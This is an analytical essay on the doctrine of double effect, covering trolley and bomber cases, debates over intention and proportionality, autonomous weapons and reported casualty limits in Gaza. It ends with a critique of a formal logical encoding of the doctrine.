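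Expertise in philosophy may not make people less susceptible to the order in which such cases are presented. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) cite their earlier finding that order influenced professional philosophers no less than other people.

Defenders of the doctrine can't simply dismiss the loop and keep the other cases, though, because people also rate the ordinary switch as less permissible after the footbridge case. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, argue that order influences judgments only of acts that people normally accept, and only when an act they consider wrong comes immediately before. Their experiment largely confirmed this. If sensitivity to order disqualifies the loop, it also casts doubt on the approval of the switch, which defenders often cite in the doctrine's favour.

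### If Kamm's answer fails

A defender who rejects Kamm's answer can accept that the bystander intends to hit the man and conclude that turning the trolley is impermissible. The extra track then matters because it makes the man's body necessary to the rescue, even though the trolley never reaches that track. This position is not outlandish, given how divided people are about Ned.

Thomson later held that a bystander should not throw even the ordinary switch. This makes the absolute version of the doctrine easier to hold, although *Thomson's Trolley Problem* argues that her view is mistaken. If she is right, the claim that the extra track makes no difference no longer shows that the bystander may throw the switch in the loop. Some defenders of the absolute version never accepted that the bystander may do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Elizabeth Anscombe, who denied in 1982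 that the doctrine allows anyone to turn the trolley.

The weaker version of the doctrine could permit turning the trolley in the loop, since saving five people might justify using the man. But pushing a man off the footbridge also saves five people and kills one. If saving five justifies using the man in the loop, it should also justify the push, unless something besides the means condition counts against pushing.

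On this view, using someone as a means counts against an act, but so could physical contact or the creation of a new threat. The doctrine then cannot explain the trolley cases by itself, but it may still explain why the terror bomber's raid is worse than the tactical bomber's. Both pilots create a new threat and neither touches his victims, so these factors do not distinguish the two raids.

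## Should an agent deciding what to do look at its own intentions?

Defenders of the doctrine rely heavily on the case of the two bombers because the pilots seem to differ only in what they intend. Thomson and T. M. Scanlon agree that the pilots differ only in this way, but deny that the difference affects what either pilot is permitted to do.

In the usual example, the pilots bomb different targets, so it doesn't cleanly test this disagreement. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, gives them the same target, a military facility beside a children's hospital. Both pilots are fighting a just war, and bombing the facility will also destroy the hospital. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility. The terror bomber attacks it only because the explosion will destroy the hospital, and he expects the children's deaths to frighten the enemy into surrendering.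 The doctrine can permit only the tactical bomber's raid, even though each pilot would make the same movements, kill the same children and win the war.

### The pilot who asks for advice

In *Self-Defense* (1991), Thomson imagines a pilot who has orders to bomb a town with a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and who asks us whether he may. If we believe in the doctrine, we apparently have to reply that it depends on what he would be aiming at. Thomson calls this a "queer performance" and doubts that anyone really thinks the pilot should decide by "looking inward". Scanlon gives a similar example in *Intention and Permissibility*, his symposium with Dancy, in which a commander describes a planned raid to the Prime Minister and asks whether it is permissible. It would be bizarre for the Prime Minister to answer that it depends on whether the commander would intend the civilian deaths.

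Thomson made the same point about medicine in 1999. A dying patient is in great pain. The only drug that will relieve the pain will also kill him, and he wants it. His doctor dislikes him and is pleased at the thought of his death. Her motive is a serious moral fault, but Scanlon agrees with Thomson that the patient should not have to wait for a doctor with better intentions.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

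1. If the doctrine is true, whether a pilot may drop his bombs can depend on what he would intend in dropping them.
2. If it can depend on that, a pilot who wants to know whether he may drop them must look inward at his own intentions.
3. No pilot should have to settle the question by looking inward.
4. Therefore, the doctrine is false.

Premise 3 combines two objections. The first is that the pilot would be paying attention to himself instead of the world. The second is that the answer would depend on facts about him when it should depend on facts about the target and the victims. Joshua Stuchlik considers these objections separately and rejects both in his chapter *The Irrelevance Theory and More Objections* (2021).

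Thomson supports the complaint about the facts with another story. Alfred wants his dying wife to die sooner, so he buys something he believes to be poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks it is surely permissible for Alfred to give it to her, since she needs it to live and his bad intention does not change that.

She argues that fault is irrelevant to whether a person may do something, and concludes that intention is therefore irrelevant too. We already separate fault from wrongdoing when we excuse someone who did wrong through no fault of his own. Alfred is the reverse case, because he is gravely at fault for doing something permissible.

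### Guiding a decision and judging how someone made it

Scanlon thinks that even if intentions don't affect permissibility, the doctrine seems plausible because people confuse two uses of a moral principle. Someone deciding what to do uses it to find out which considerations count for or against an act. A critic uses it to judge whether the agent took those considerations into account properly.

*Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Moschella, 2023) recounts an example from Scanlon's 2008 book *Moral Dimensions*. Scanlon promises to sell you his house but breaks the promise because someone else will pay more. A critic can fairly say he acted selfishly. But the sale was wrong because he had promised you the house, and the promise is what he should have thought about when deciding.

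Scanlon explains the case of the ordinary bombers in the same way. In war, people may use deadly force only for a military objective, and only if they take care to limit civilian casualties and expect them to be proportionate. Killing civilians to frighten the rest is not a military objective, so a terror raid has no justification, whatever the pilot intends. We can rightly criticise the pilot for treating terror as a good reason to kill, but that mistake is not what makes the raid wrong.

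Scanlon's view and the doctrine give different answers about the two pilots with the same target. Scanlon holds that a raid that destroys a munitions plant and also demoralises the public is permissible exactly when it would be permissible as a raid on the plant alone. Both pilots may therefore drop their bombs, even though the terror bomber reasons badly.

Scanlon doesn't claim that intentions never matter. Suppose you tell a close friend your campaign strategy while she secretly intends to run for the same office. She wrongs you by letting you continue, but Scanlon thinks this is because you are confiding in her on a false assumption. He leaves open whether an intention can ever make an act wrong more directly.

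These criticisms have been influential. McMahan, who edited the journal *Ethics* between 2000 and 2007, recalls submissions from junior philosophers that dismissed the doctrine in a footnote. He thought the doctrine had probably become a minority position among moral philosophers.

### Choosing a plan

Defenders can deny premise 2, that the pilot would have to look inward. A pilot chooses a plan and can examine its steps before he acts, so he does not have to discover afterward what he was trying to do. In Moschella's terms, he adopts a proposal that includes his end and all the means he thinks necessary to achieve it.

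The children's deaths are a step in the terror bomber's plan but only a foreseen side effect of the tactical bomber's. Either pilot could write down his plan and check it as he would check his route.

McMahan adds that a conscientious pilot usually has no settled intention until he has worked out what he may do, so he would learn little by examining his intentions. A pilot who already plans to spread terror can sensibly ask whether he may act for that reason. We could therefore give Thomson's pilot better advice, which he can follow without examining his intentions: he may bomb the facility to destroy it, but not to kill the children.

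This answers the complaint about attention but not the one about the facts, because the two plans still involve the same bombs and the same deaths. Moschella replies that the plan determines the kind of act. Someone who shoots an attacker to get away is defending himself, while someone who shoots the same attacker to rid the community of a criminal commits homicide. If she is right, an agent who decides between proposals is already deciding what to intend, and Scanlon's distinction begs the question.

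Moschella's view rests on natural law theory, in which it is always wrong to intend the destruction of a basic good such as life. She argues that the doctrine depends on a theory of this general kind. Someone who rejects the theory has less reason to believe that the two pilots perform different acts.

Premise 3 is also doubtful. Holton suggests that people facing temptation often need to examine their own intentions. A pilot whose family died in an enemy raid might be wise to ask himself whether he is exaggerating the importance of the facility. Holton thinks this undercuts Thomson and Scanlon's argument but does not by itself restore the doctrine. The pilot's self-examination may help him judge his own raid correctly even if it isn't what makes the raid right or wrong.

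In *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, FitzPatrick (2003) argues that the critics misunderstand how intention enters the doctrine, which he restates using the distinction between types and tokens. A type is a kind of act, such as bombing a factory to destroy it, and a token is one particular performance of that act. This suggests a way to deny premise 1. Under the doctrine, whether the raid is permissible could depend on whether there is an acceptable plan for it, whatever this particular pilot intends.

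On that reading, however, both pilots may bomb the facility, as Scanlon already believed. Frugé (2018) raises another problem for versions of the doctrine that appeal to possible good intentions. A pilot could also fly the same raid with a bad intention, and Frugé sees no reason to give the good one priority.

### Acting on a justification

Defenders who want different verdicts on the two pilots have to explain how the same facts can justify one raid and not the other. They can argue that a justification applies only to someone who acts on it. Suppose a man shoots his rival out of jealousy, unaware that the rival was about to shoot him. Self-defence could have justified the shot, but he wasn't defending himself. Similarly, the value of destroying the facility may justify a raid by a pilot who wants to destroy it. The terror bomber acts for a different reason, and McMahan notes that even Thomson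 can agree this reason does not justify killing children.

Thomson could answer that it is enough for a justification to exist, and that ignoring it is only a fault in the agent. The example of the jealous man does not settle this dispute, since people who disagree about the pilots will probably disagree about him too.

This defence may also condemn too much. Scanlon imagines a woman who hates a man but saves his life, because his death would leave his heir with more money to spend on a political campaign against her. Saving him is clearly permissible. Cavanaugh's *Double-effect Reasoning Defended* (2014) responds to Scanlon's charge that the doctrine forbids badly motivated people from doing what they are obliged to do.

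McMahan answers that people must avoid acting for wrongful reasons but need not act for the best one. Limiting an opponent's campaign funds is not a wrongful aim. Fear of prison is likewise a permissible reason not to steal, even if it is a person's only reason.

Scanlon also argues that people can choose what to do but not what to see as a reason. If so, it seems pointless to tell the terror bomber to act for a better reason. McMahan replies with the example of someone who could easily save a stranger but cares nothing for her and would gain nothing. Her need is the only reason to save her, and he doesn't see it as a reason. If permissibility covered only what he can choose, he would do nothing wrong by letting her die. McMahan thinks we rightly expect him to deliberate until he sees the reason, and we can expect the same of the terror bomber.

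Alfred is a more awkward case because he wrongly thinks he is holding poison, and so has no acceptable reason to give it to his wife. But a loving husband with the same false belief would have the same problem. McMahan therefore attributes the puzzle to Alfred's ignorance, because what he may do given the facts can differ from what he may do given his beliefs. The terror bomber is a better test of whether intention matters, because he knows what his bombs will do and could adopt the tactical bomber's plan.

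### If the hospital empties before the raid

Suppose the hospital staff move all the children to safety while the pilots are on their way, and both pilots hear about it by radio. The tactical bomber carries on and is relieved that nobody will die. The terror bomber no longer has a reason to attack, so he may turn back or go looking for the children. Moschella points out that the tactical bomber will also plan his attack for a time when fewer civilians are around, and choose a more accurate bomb if he has one. The terror bomber has no reason to do either.

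Bennett used a similar question to find out what each pilot intends. Here the answer also gives other people a practical reason to care about those intentions. We can expect the same number of deaths from each pilot only if we assume that both will carry out the raid as planned. Before take-off, the terror bomber may be more dangerous, which may explain some of our unease about him.

Thomson and Scanlon can accept this. They treat the pilot's intention as evidence about what the pilot will do later, and they hold that each later act needs its own justification. Chasing the children's buses would be wrong because the buses are not a military target. But if the bombs are about to fall and nothing has changed, the intention provides no further useful evidence, and on their view the two raids are equally permissible.

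Kamm and McMahan both discuss the possibility that the bystander in the loop case could free the man after turning the trolley, but McMahan draws a stronger conclusion from it. He thinks she must free him, even though the five would then die, so he finds it hard to believe that she may turn the trolley in the first place.

To extend this reasoning to the pilots, suppose the bombs have a delayed fuse and each pilot can still warn the hospital. The tactical bomber can warn it and still achieve everything he wanted, but the terror bomber can succeed only by keeping quiet. This suggests that something was wrong with the terror bomber's plan from the start, although a critic could reply that only his silence would be wrong.

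McMahan also considers a commander choosing between two pilots. One has the right aim but would probably be shot down or miss. The other is highly skilled but wants only to destroy the hospital. McMahan thinks the skilled pilot would act impermissibly but that the commander may still send him, because the mission's success matters more than preventing a wrong that lies only in the pilot's intention. By the same reasoning, a hospital manager who accepts the doctrine need not make Thomson's patient wait for a doctor with better intentions. But if the children might leave before the raid, the commander should consider that the skilled pilot may return without bombing the facility.

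### Can the rules of war replace intention?

Scanlon still has to explain why terrifying civilians can't count as a military objective. Moschella objects that Scanlon assumes this rule without defending it, and that the rule seems designed to give the right answer about the bombers. McMahan argues that military advantage has no value in itself and justifies deaths only because it helps to win a just war.

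McMahan imagines an enemy government that surrenders automatically if public support for the war falls below a certain level. A pilot ends the war by bombing a district full of the war's supporters, without terrifying anyone or gaining a military advantage first. If a military advantage is only a neutral step towards victory, killing civilians without that step should be no worse than killing them with it. Yet most people would condemn this raid. McMahan also credits Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen with the point that Scanlon's rule could permit killing civilians to demoralise enemy soldiers, since the soldiers might desert and give the pilot's side a military advantage.

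Scanlon could reply that what matters is whether the deaths cause the victory, regardless of what anyone intends. But suppose the deaths from a tactical bomber's raid happen to terrify the enemy into surrendering before the loss of the facility has any effect. Thomson and McMahan agree that winning the war this way does not make his raid wrong.

Thomson suggested in 1991 that terror bombing may be wrong because it is usually, or even always, unnecessary. If that is why it is wrong, it would be permissible whenever it was necessary. McMahan observes that many military and political leaders have not shared Thomson's confidence that attacks on military targets work better.

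The argument about advice shows that a pilot can learn most of what he needs by studying the target, the likely deaths and the alternatives, but not that he may bomb the facility in order to kill the children. McMahan thinks intention still gives the simplest explanation of why terror bombing is wrong, though he concedes that he might not include intention if he were designing morality from scratch.

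### Blame and character

Even if intentions are irrelevant to permissibility, they may matter when we judge people. Markoč (2016), who takes Thomson's side, allows that they can indicate what kind of people we are and whether we deserve praise or blame. Thomson notes that one could reinterpret the doctrine as a principle about fault, but then it would not address what anyone may do.

The difference between a means and a side effect may not matter much to character either. Scanlon cites Bennett, who doubts that it does. The spiteful doctor seems worse than a kind one, but she wants her patient dead for its own sake, while the terror bomber wants deaths only as a means.

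Masek disagrees with Bennett, arguing in *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010) that whether an act is permissible depends partly on how it shapes the agent's character. His book *Intention, Character, and Double Effect* adds that intending a death shapes character differently from knowingly causing one. He admits that any justification for this eventually "bumps up against the limits of rational analysis".

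Moschella, who defends the doctrine, accepts that people who intend a death are not always more blameworthy than people who only foresee it. She discusses two arsonists from the recent literature. Alan burns down a building for money, knowing that someone inside will die. Bobby burns down a house to kill the person inside, because a client is paying him for the death. Both regret the death, and Moschella finds them equally culpable. The doctrine forbids Alan's fire too, although he only foresees the death, for the same reason that it condemns Foot's oil merchants.

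## How much good must outweigh a side effect, and can a machine weigh it?

Alan's arson fails the proportionality condition because the money he earns cannot justify the death he foresees.

Philosophers and theologians have meant much more by the proportionality condition than that an act's benefits must exceed its harms.

### Which goods and harms count

Some benefits may not count, although a plain sum would include them all. Suppose a war would revive a depressed economy. McMahan (2014) sets out an argument for ignoring benefits like this. On this argument, only certain aims, such as stopping an invasion, can justify the killing that war involves, so other good effects can't help make a war proportionate.

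*Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) describes a theory that differs from a plain sum of benefits and harms in two more ways. Whether a benefit or harm counts can depend on how it came about, and the harms an act directly causes can weigh more than the benefits it produces. For example, a raid that saves eleven people and directly kills ten has a positive total, but it is disproportionate if each death counts twice as much as each life saved.

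Moschella doubts that one can usually calculate whether the good outweighs the harm. Trolley cases make this look easy because they describe people only by number. If the one person on the side track is your eight-year-old daughter, or the five are escaped murderers, counting lives is no longer enough to decide what to do. In her natural law theory, goods such as life, knowledge and friendship have no common measure.

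She therefore replaces the sum with moral tests, chiefly a test of fairness based on the Golden Rule. Suppose a commander wants to bomb a small, unimportant munitions factory in a crowded city. He should ask whether he would still bomb it if it stood next to a camp holding prisoners from his own army. If not, he is treating the enemy's civilians unfairly. This test exposes double standards, but a commander who cared just as little about his own side's prisoners would pass it. He would find it harder to pass Moschella's broader version, in which he imagines being one of the victims.

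Catholic textbooks of moral theology offered more detailed guidance. Cataldo reports that their authors generally recognised five standards for judging whether a reason is serious enough to tolerate a bad effect. For the tactical bomber, they might work like this:

1. How bad is the effect? Killing the factory's neighbours requires a stronger reason than breaking their windows.
2. How much does it depend on the act? The raid adds less harm if the neighbours' houses are about to burn down anyway.
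3. How close is it to the act? Deaths in the explosion may weigh more than deaths from a shortage months later.
4. How certain is it? A small chance of hitting a house is easier to justify than a certainty.
5. How strong is the agent's duty to prevent it? The pilot may owe more to civilians whom his army has promised to protect.

Adding up benefits and harms can account for how bad and how likely a harm is, and can leave out harm that would happen anyway. It has no obvious way to include how closely the act is connected to the harm, or a special duty to the victims. But these five standards have no set weights, so two careful people could apply them all and still disagree.

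### When the best total fails

An act can also produce far more good than harm and still fail the minimization requirement, especially if the agent must give up some of the benefit to spare others, as Walzer holds. Suppose a commander can attack a munitions factory in three ways and knows how many lives each would save and cost:

| Attack | Lives saved | Bystanders killed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
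| Heavy bombing by day | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Lighter bombing at night | 85 | 8 | 77 |
| Sabotage of one machine | 20 | 1 | 19 |

The heavy bombing has the best total, and it might be proportionate if it were the only option. But the night raid achieves most of the good and kills twelve fewer bystanders, so on Walzer's view the commander should choose it. A program that selected only for the highest total, or for any total above a fixed threshold, would allow the heavy bombing.

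Someone who counts all lives equally will object that the night raid lets 15 people die to spare 12. Defenders of the raid have to reply that killing bystanders is worse than failing to save people, which is one reason to give direct harms extra weight.

Minimization also cannot mean reducing harm no matter how much good is lost, since the commander would then have to cancel every raid. Moving from the night raid to sabotage would give up 65 lives to spare seven. It seems reasonable to demand the smaller sacrifice and not the larger one, but Walzer's requirement does not set a ratio of lives given up to lives spared, which a program would need.

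### Does proportionality do all the work?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nancy Davis (1984) and Alison McIntyre (2001) objected that the proportionality condition is vague, because it requires only that the agent have a good enough reason. They argued that we need more specific principles about the kind of case to decide whether the agent has such a reason, and that those principles then justify the act without the doctrine.

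When a doctor gives a dying patient a drug that might shorten his life, it matters whether the patient consents, but consent is not an amount of benefit to weigh against a harm. In wartime, it matters whether the attacker warned civilians. A risky operation is justified partly because it gives the patient a better chance of survival than he would have without it. On this view, the doctrine's standard examples may have little in common except that each is an exception to the general ban on killing.

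In the footbridge case, Moschella counts the heavy man's death as a side effect, and thinks the push is wrong because it is unfair to force him to block the trolley. She therefore uses her proportionality condition to rule out the push, although many people treat this case as the clearest success of the means condition.

Defenders of the doctrine can reply with cases such as the two bombers, where the totals are equal, so proportionality cannot permit one raid and forbid the other. *Reconsidering Double Effect* (2016), a post on the law blog Dorf on Law, notes that people accept proportionate civilian deaths in attacks on military targets. Few of them conclude that an army may aim at civilians whenever demoralising the enemy would bring a comparable advantage.

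This reply shows that proportionality is not the only condition that forbids acts. It doesn't show that the means condition ever justifies anything, which was Davis and McIntyre's main complaint. Scanlon would instead explain the verdict on the bombers by denying that terror is a military objective. On either explanation, someone still has to decide whether the good is great enough.

### The legal rule

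International law requires a similar decision. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Civilian harm includes deaths, injuries and damage to property. Whether an attack is lawful under this rule depends on what the attacker expects beforehand, even if the actual harm turns out to be much greater or smaller.

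Trumbull (2023), in *Proportionality, Double Effects, and the Innocent Bystander Problem in War*, thinks the proportionality rule is probably modelled on the doctrine of double effect. He does not think the doctrine can justify killing civilians who have done nothing to lose their right to life, so he holds that a lawful attack may still be immoral. But he would keep the rule because, he argues, if the law banned all incidental harm, states would be tempted to widen the class of people they may attack directly.

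The proportionality rule sets no maximum number of deaths. Zając (2023) divides the judgment it requires into three parts: estimating the civilian harm, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive.

Software already helps with the estimate, which mostly involves predicting what an explosion will do to its surroundings. But a strike may also kill people indirectly. A strike on a bridge might also damage a power station, and people might die because they can't charge their phones to call an ambulance. Zając thinks attackers must count these deaths too. He suggests giving the machine a database of power stations, waterworks and similar sites, with restrictions on attacking anything near them.

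A commander can often predict roughly how many people an attack will kill, but rarely how many it will save, because its military advantage depends on the rest of the plan. Destroying one tank may achieve little, unless the tank blocks a road that a major offensive is about to use.

Even with perfect forecasts, the good and the harm would have no common unit. Zając describes an American captain who came under fire with two wounded men and launched missiles at a building that he knew contained a mother and child. If the wounded men would otherwise have died, one can at least compare lives with lives. The philosopher Thomas Hurka held that an army must weigh its soldiers' lives against enemy civilians' lives at roughly one to one. Zając infers that the captain would not have been justified in firing if he had seen two mothers with two children each. But this ratio does not help decide how many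 homes an army may destroy to capture a hill.

Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, warned that he would not arrive at simple conditions that people could apply "mechanically" to acts of war, partly because the facts are complex and disputed, and partly because different versions of the proportionality conditions give different answers even when everyone agrees on the facts. Better sensors and faster computers can help establish the facts, but they can't settle which version to use.

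Some writers have proposed grids for the comparison. One rates both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial. The answer is clear at the extremes, but somebody still has to decide what counts as "moderate". A program might instead learn from human judgments, but Zając doubts that lawyers and ethicists could supply enough correctly solved cases.

Programmers would also have to decide what the machine does in doubtful cases. Zając reads the law as allowing an attack unless the harm is clearly excessive. The legal philosopher Adil Haque defends a stricter moral rule, under which soldiers should hold fire unless the attack is clearly proportionate. Because so many cases are unclear, the choice between these rules could affect more strikes than any improvement in the estimates.

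### Making the judgment in advance

Zając accepts that programs without human-level understanding cannot judge whether harm is excessive. He proposes three ways people can avoid relying on an autonomous weapon to make that judgment.

One proposal is to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians. Zając thinks this would allow almost all air combat, most naval combat, and fighting in deserts and closed military zones. A machine is also expendable, so it can hold its fire until the enemy shoots, or be sacrificed to protect bystanders. If it took the risk that Walzer expects soldiers to accept, the loss would be money instead of lives. This is the safest proposal because nobody has to compare harm with advantage. But it works only while civilians stay out of the zone, and it doesn't help with fighting in towns, where the problem is worst.

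Another option is for a commander to decide before the strike how much civilian harm would be excessive for each target, such as a particular rail junction. The machine then estimates the harm and holds fire if the estimate exceeds that limit. Human pilots already fly under such limits, and Zając points out that a pilot who wants his mission to succeed may be tempted to lower the estimate. The limit must also expire, because a target's importance can change. A rail link will probably matter as much tomorrow, but a building central to the enemy's defence may become unimportant within an hour.

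This proposal is convincing because someone who knows the plan does the weighing. However, a limit alone does not minimize harm. If the commander in the earlier example allowed up to 20 deaths, a machine that only compared its estimate with the limit could carry out the heavy daytime bombing, even though the night raid would kill eight. To minimize harm, the machine would also need to search for less harmful attacks and know how much military success to give up for them.

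Zając's most controversial proposal covers targets that the machine finds for itself. Commanders would give each class of target, such as tanks in one sector of the front, a "price tag": the number of civilian deaths they would accept for destroying one. They would revise it every few days. Critics object that nobody can say a factory is worth a particular number of civilians. Zając replies that exact numbers are unnecessary, because reasonable people can agree that killing a hundred civilians to destroy a tank is almost always excessive and that killing one usually isn't.

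But people who agree about one and a hundred may disagree about five and twenty, and the program needs a definite limit. Zając also compares price tags with the formulas hospitals use to ration treatment. Those formulas distribute help among people who need it, whereas a price tag sets how many people an army may kill for the sake of something else.

Zając argues that price tags would make machines cautious, because they would ignore any special value a tank had in a particular battle. This is plausible for working tanks, but a machine may fail to recognise an abandoned one and accept civilian deaths for almost no advantage. He expects commanders to allow for such mistakes.

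A limit of two civilian deaths per tank, applied to a thousand tanks, permits up to two thousand deaths. Each strike might look acceptable alone, but somebody should also compare the total with what the campaign achieves.

### Casualty limits in Gaza

The Israeli army has reportedly used preset limits in war. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that the officers said marked suspected militants in Gaza. According to the officers, early in the war the army allowed strikes that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. Lavender recommended targets to people and did not launch attacks itself, but these limits resemble Zając's price tags, applied to militants rather than tanks.

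The army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said its procedures required a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each target.

In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking Israeli officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day, but said it had followed the law. The reporting strengthened the evidence that the army used numerical limits on civilian harm, but did not establish whether particular strikes were proportionate.

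The officers who spoke to +972 also criticised the estimates. They said software estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who had lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents thought to have left. If half had left, a house where ten people had lived was counted as holding five, even if all ten were still inside. A strike could therefore fall within the limit according to the estimate and still kill far more people than the limit allowed.

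## How has the doctrine been written into code?

A limit on civilian deaths is easy to program, because the software only has to compare the estimated deaths with the limit. The means condition is harder, because it needs a definition of "means" that a computer can check. The condition on intention needs some record of what the agent intends.

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, by the computer scientists Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord, states the doctrine in a formal language and provides a program that can check an action against it. By their account, John Mikhail had used some symbolic notation in 2011, but not enough for a computer to work with. Martin Mose Bentzen had given a mathematical version of a simple form of the doctrine in 2016, but no program to run it. Two other groups had already written working programs.

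### Facts, events and intentions

The encoding builds on the event calculus, a logic for reasoning about change that Bob Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. It describes the world through fluents, which are facts that can be true at one time and false at another, such as "the trolley is on track 1". Once an event makes a fluent true, it stays true until another event makes it false. Given the trolley's starting position and speed, a program can calculate where the trolley will be at time 23 and whom it will hit on the way.

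The event calculus does not represent an agent's state of mind, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord add operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires and intends. The expression I(a, t, φ) means that agent a intends, at time t, that φ be true. Another operator, O, expresses what an agent ought to do in a particular situation.

Ordinary logic lets us swap two names for the same thing, so intention needs its own operator to block the swap. Suppose someone knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, but doesn't know that Moe is the killer. If Moe owns the knife, swapping the names "proves" that they do know Moe is the killer, which is a contradiction. Intentions raise the same problem. A pilot may intend to bomb the grey building without intending to bomb the school, even if the grey building is the school.

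In the paper's simulations, the agent's intentions come from its duties. The programmer specifies that the agent ought to save two people, and a rule turns a duty the agent believes it has into an intention. No rule in the paper extends that intention to the steps the agent takes to reach its goal.

### Four conditions and a missing fifth

In the formulas below, Γ stands for everything in the program's database, from the laws of motion to the positions of the people. The sign ⊢ means that a statement follows from the database, and ⊬ means that it does not. Agent a is considering action α at time t in situation σ.

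F1. The action is not forbidden.

$$\Gamma \nvdash \mathbf{O}(a, t, \sigma, \neg happens(action(a, \alpha), t))$$

The condition is met if it does not follow that the agent ought to refrain from the action. The paper prints an extra "not" in front of the O, the symbol for "ought", which would reverse the condition. Someone has to specify beforehand which kinds of action are forbidden.

F2. The good outweighs the bad by more than a set margin, γ.

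$$\Gamma \vdash \sum_{y=t+1}^{H} \Big( \sum_{f \in \alpha_I} \mu(f, y) - \sum_{f \in \alpha_T} \mu(f, y) \Big) > \gamma$$

Here μ(f, y) is the value of fact f at moment y. For every moment up to a horizon H, the program adds the values of the facts the action starts (α_I) and subtracts the values of those it ends (α_T).

F3a. The agent intends at least one good effect. This can be a good fact that the action starts (f_g) or a bad fact that it ends (f_b).

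$$\Gamma \vdash \exists f_g \in \alpha_I\, \mathbf{I}(a, t, Holds(f_g, y)) \;\lor\; \exists f_b \in \alpha_T\, \mathbf{I}(a, t, \neg Holds(f_b, y))$$

F3b. The agent intends no bad effect. For every bad fact that the action starts and every good fact that it ends:

$$\Gamma \nvdash \mathbf{I}(a, t, Holds(f_b, y)) \quad \text{and} \quad \Gamma \nvdash \mathbf{I}(a, t, \neg Holds(f_g, y))$$

F4 is the condition that no bad effect is a means to a good one. The sign ▷ stands for "is a means to", and three parallel formulas cover effects in which a fact stops being true.

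$$\Gamma \vdash \neg \rhd (Holds(f_b, t_1), Holds(f_g, t_2))$$

F3 requires the program to prove a good intention, but only to fail to prove a bad one. An agent would therefore pass if the database recorded one good intention and omitted a bad one.

F3a also usefully requires F2 to hold even when the program ignores every good effect except the intended one, so an agent cannot justify a harm by benefits it did not care about. This resembles the argument that a war's economic benefits cannot help make it proportionate.

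A longer horizon lets the program count later harms, but it also makes the fixed margin in F2 easier to reach. Suppose an action makes things better by 0.1 at every moment and the margin is 0.5. The action fails F2 if the horizon is one moment and passes if it is six, because the sum is then 0.6.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's informal version of the doctrine includes a fifth condition, taken from the philosopher Haig Khatchadourian. If the action has bad effects, the agent must prefer a situation in which it did not have to act. They left this condition for future work because it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer in circumstances that don't exist, which is computationally hard.

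They also explain this condition as meaning that the action is unavoidable, but that is a different requirement, since a person can regret a harmful act he could have avoided or welcome one he couldn't. If F5 required the action to be unavoidable, it would come close to the minimization requirement. If it doesn't, no condition compares the action with its alternatives, so a commander could satisfy the conditions with the heavy daytime raid even if the night raid would save nearly as many people and kill far fewer.

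### Deleting the victim

To find out whether a harm is a means, the program finds the people and objects mentioned in the description of the harm, deletes every statement in the database that mentions any of them, and checks whether the good effect still follows. If it does, the harm is a side effect. If the good effect comes later than the harm and no longer follows, the harm is a means.

The paper applies this to two small trolley cases. Two people, P1 and P2, stand at positions 4 and 5 on track 1, and the trolley moves one position towards them at each step. In the first case, the agent can switch the trolley from position 3 to a second track, where it will hit P3. In the second case, the agent can push P3 onto track 1 at position 3, where his body will stop the trolley.

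Each death has a value of −1, everything else has a value of 0, and the margin is 0.5. Either action causes P3's death, which contributes −1. The deaths of P1 and P2 count as bad facts that the action ends. Their values add up to −2, and the formula subtracts them, so they contribute +2. At any moment after the trolley has run its course, the sum is:

−1 − (−1 − 1) = 1

Strictly speaking, the action does not end any deaths, because P1 and P2 are alive when the agent acts. The sum works only if "ending" a death includes preventing one. The paper does not resolve this, but the program simulates each case with and without the action, so it has the information needed to identify prevented deaths.

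If the agent intended to save only P1, the sum in F3a would exclude P2 and come to −1 + 1 = 0, so the action would fail. In the simulations, the agent intends to save both, so the switch and the push each pass F1, F2, F3a and F3b.

F4 separates the two cases. Without the statements about P3, the switch still sends the trolley onto an empty track and P1 and P2 survive, so P3's death is a side effect. In the push case, removing those statements also removes the push, because P3 is the man being pushed. The trolley then kills P1 and P2, so P3's death is a means. Together, the checks took about four seconds of computing time.

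This is close to Thomson's test of whether the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished. It also answers Bennett's point that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead. The program removes the civilians themselves, not just their deaths, and without civilians no raid can terrify the public. The result therefore doesn't depend on how close seeming dead is to being dead.

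However, the deletion can remove too much. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and note that it gives less intuitive results when the two effects involve the same object, as is common in medicine. Suppose an antibiotic damages a patient's hearing on the second day and cures him on the seventh. If the program deletes every statement about the patient, it can no longer derive his cure, and the event calculus normally treats a fact as false until something makes it true. The program therefore classifies the hearing loss as a means to the cure and forbids the drug.

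The test can also be too lenient, because it detects harm to people whom the agent uses but not harm to people who are in the way. In Foot's example, cavers can escape a flood only by blowing up a companion stuck in the exit. If we delete every statement about him, the exit is clear and the others can walk out. The test therefore counts his death as a side effect and F4 permits using the dynamite, although any test for a means should at least catch this case.

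### Does the encoding cover triple effect?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their encoding also covers the doctrine of triple effect, through the condition on means. They describe this doctrine as allowing an agent to use a harm as a means if he does not explicitly intend it. In their example, Ned uses a heavy man to slow a train. They describe this as permissible according to most philosophers and to empirical studies, though only a small majority of people accepted it.

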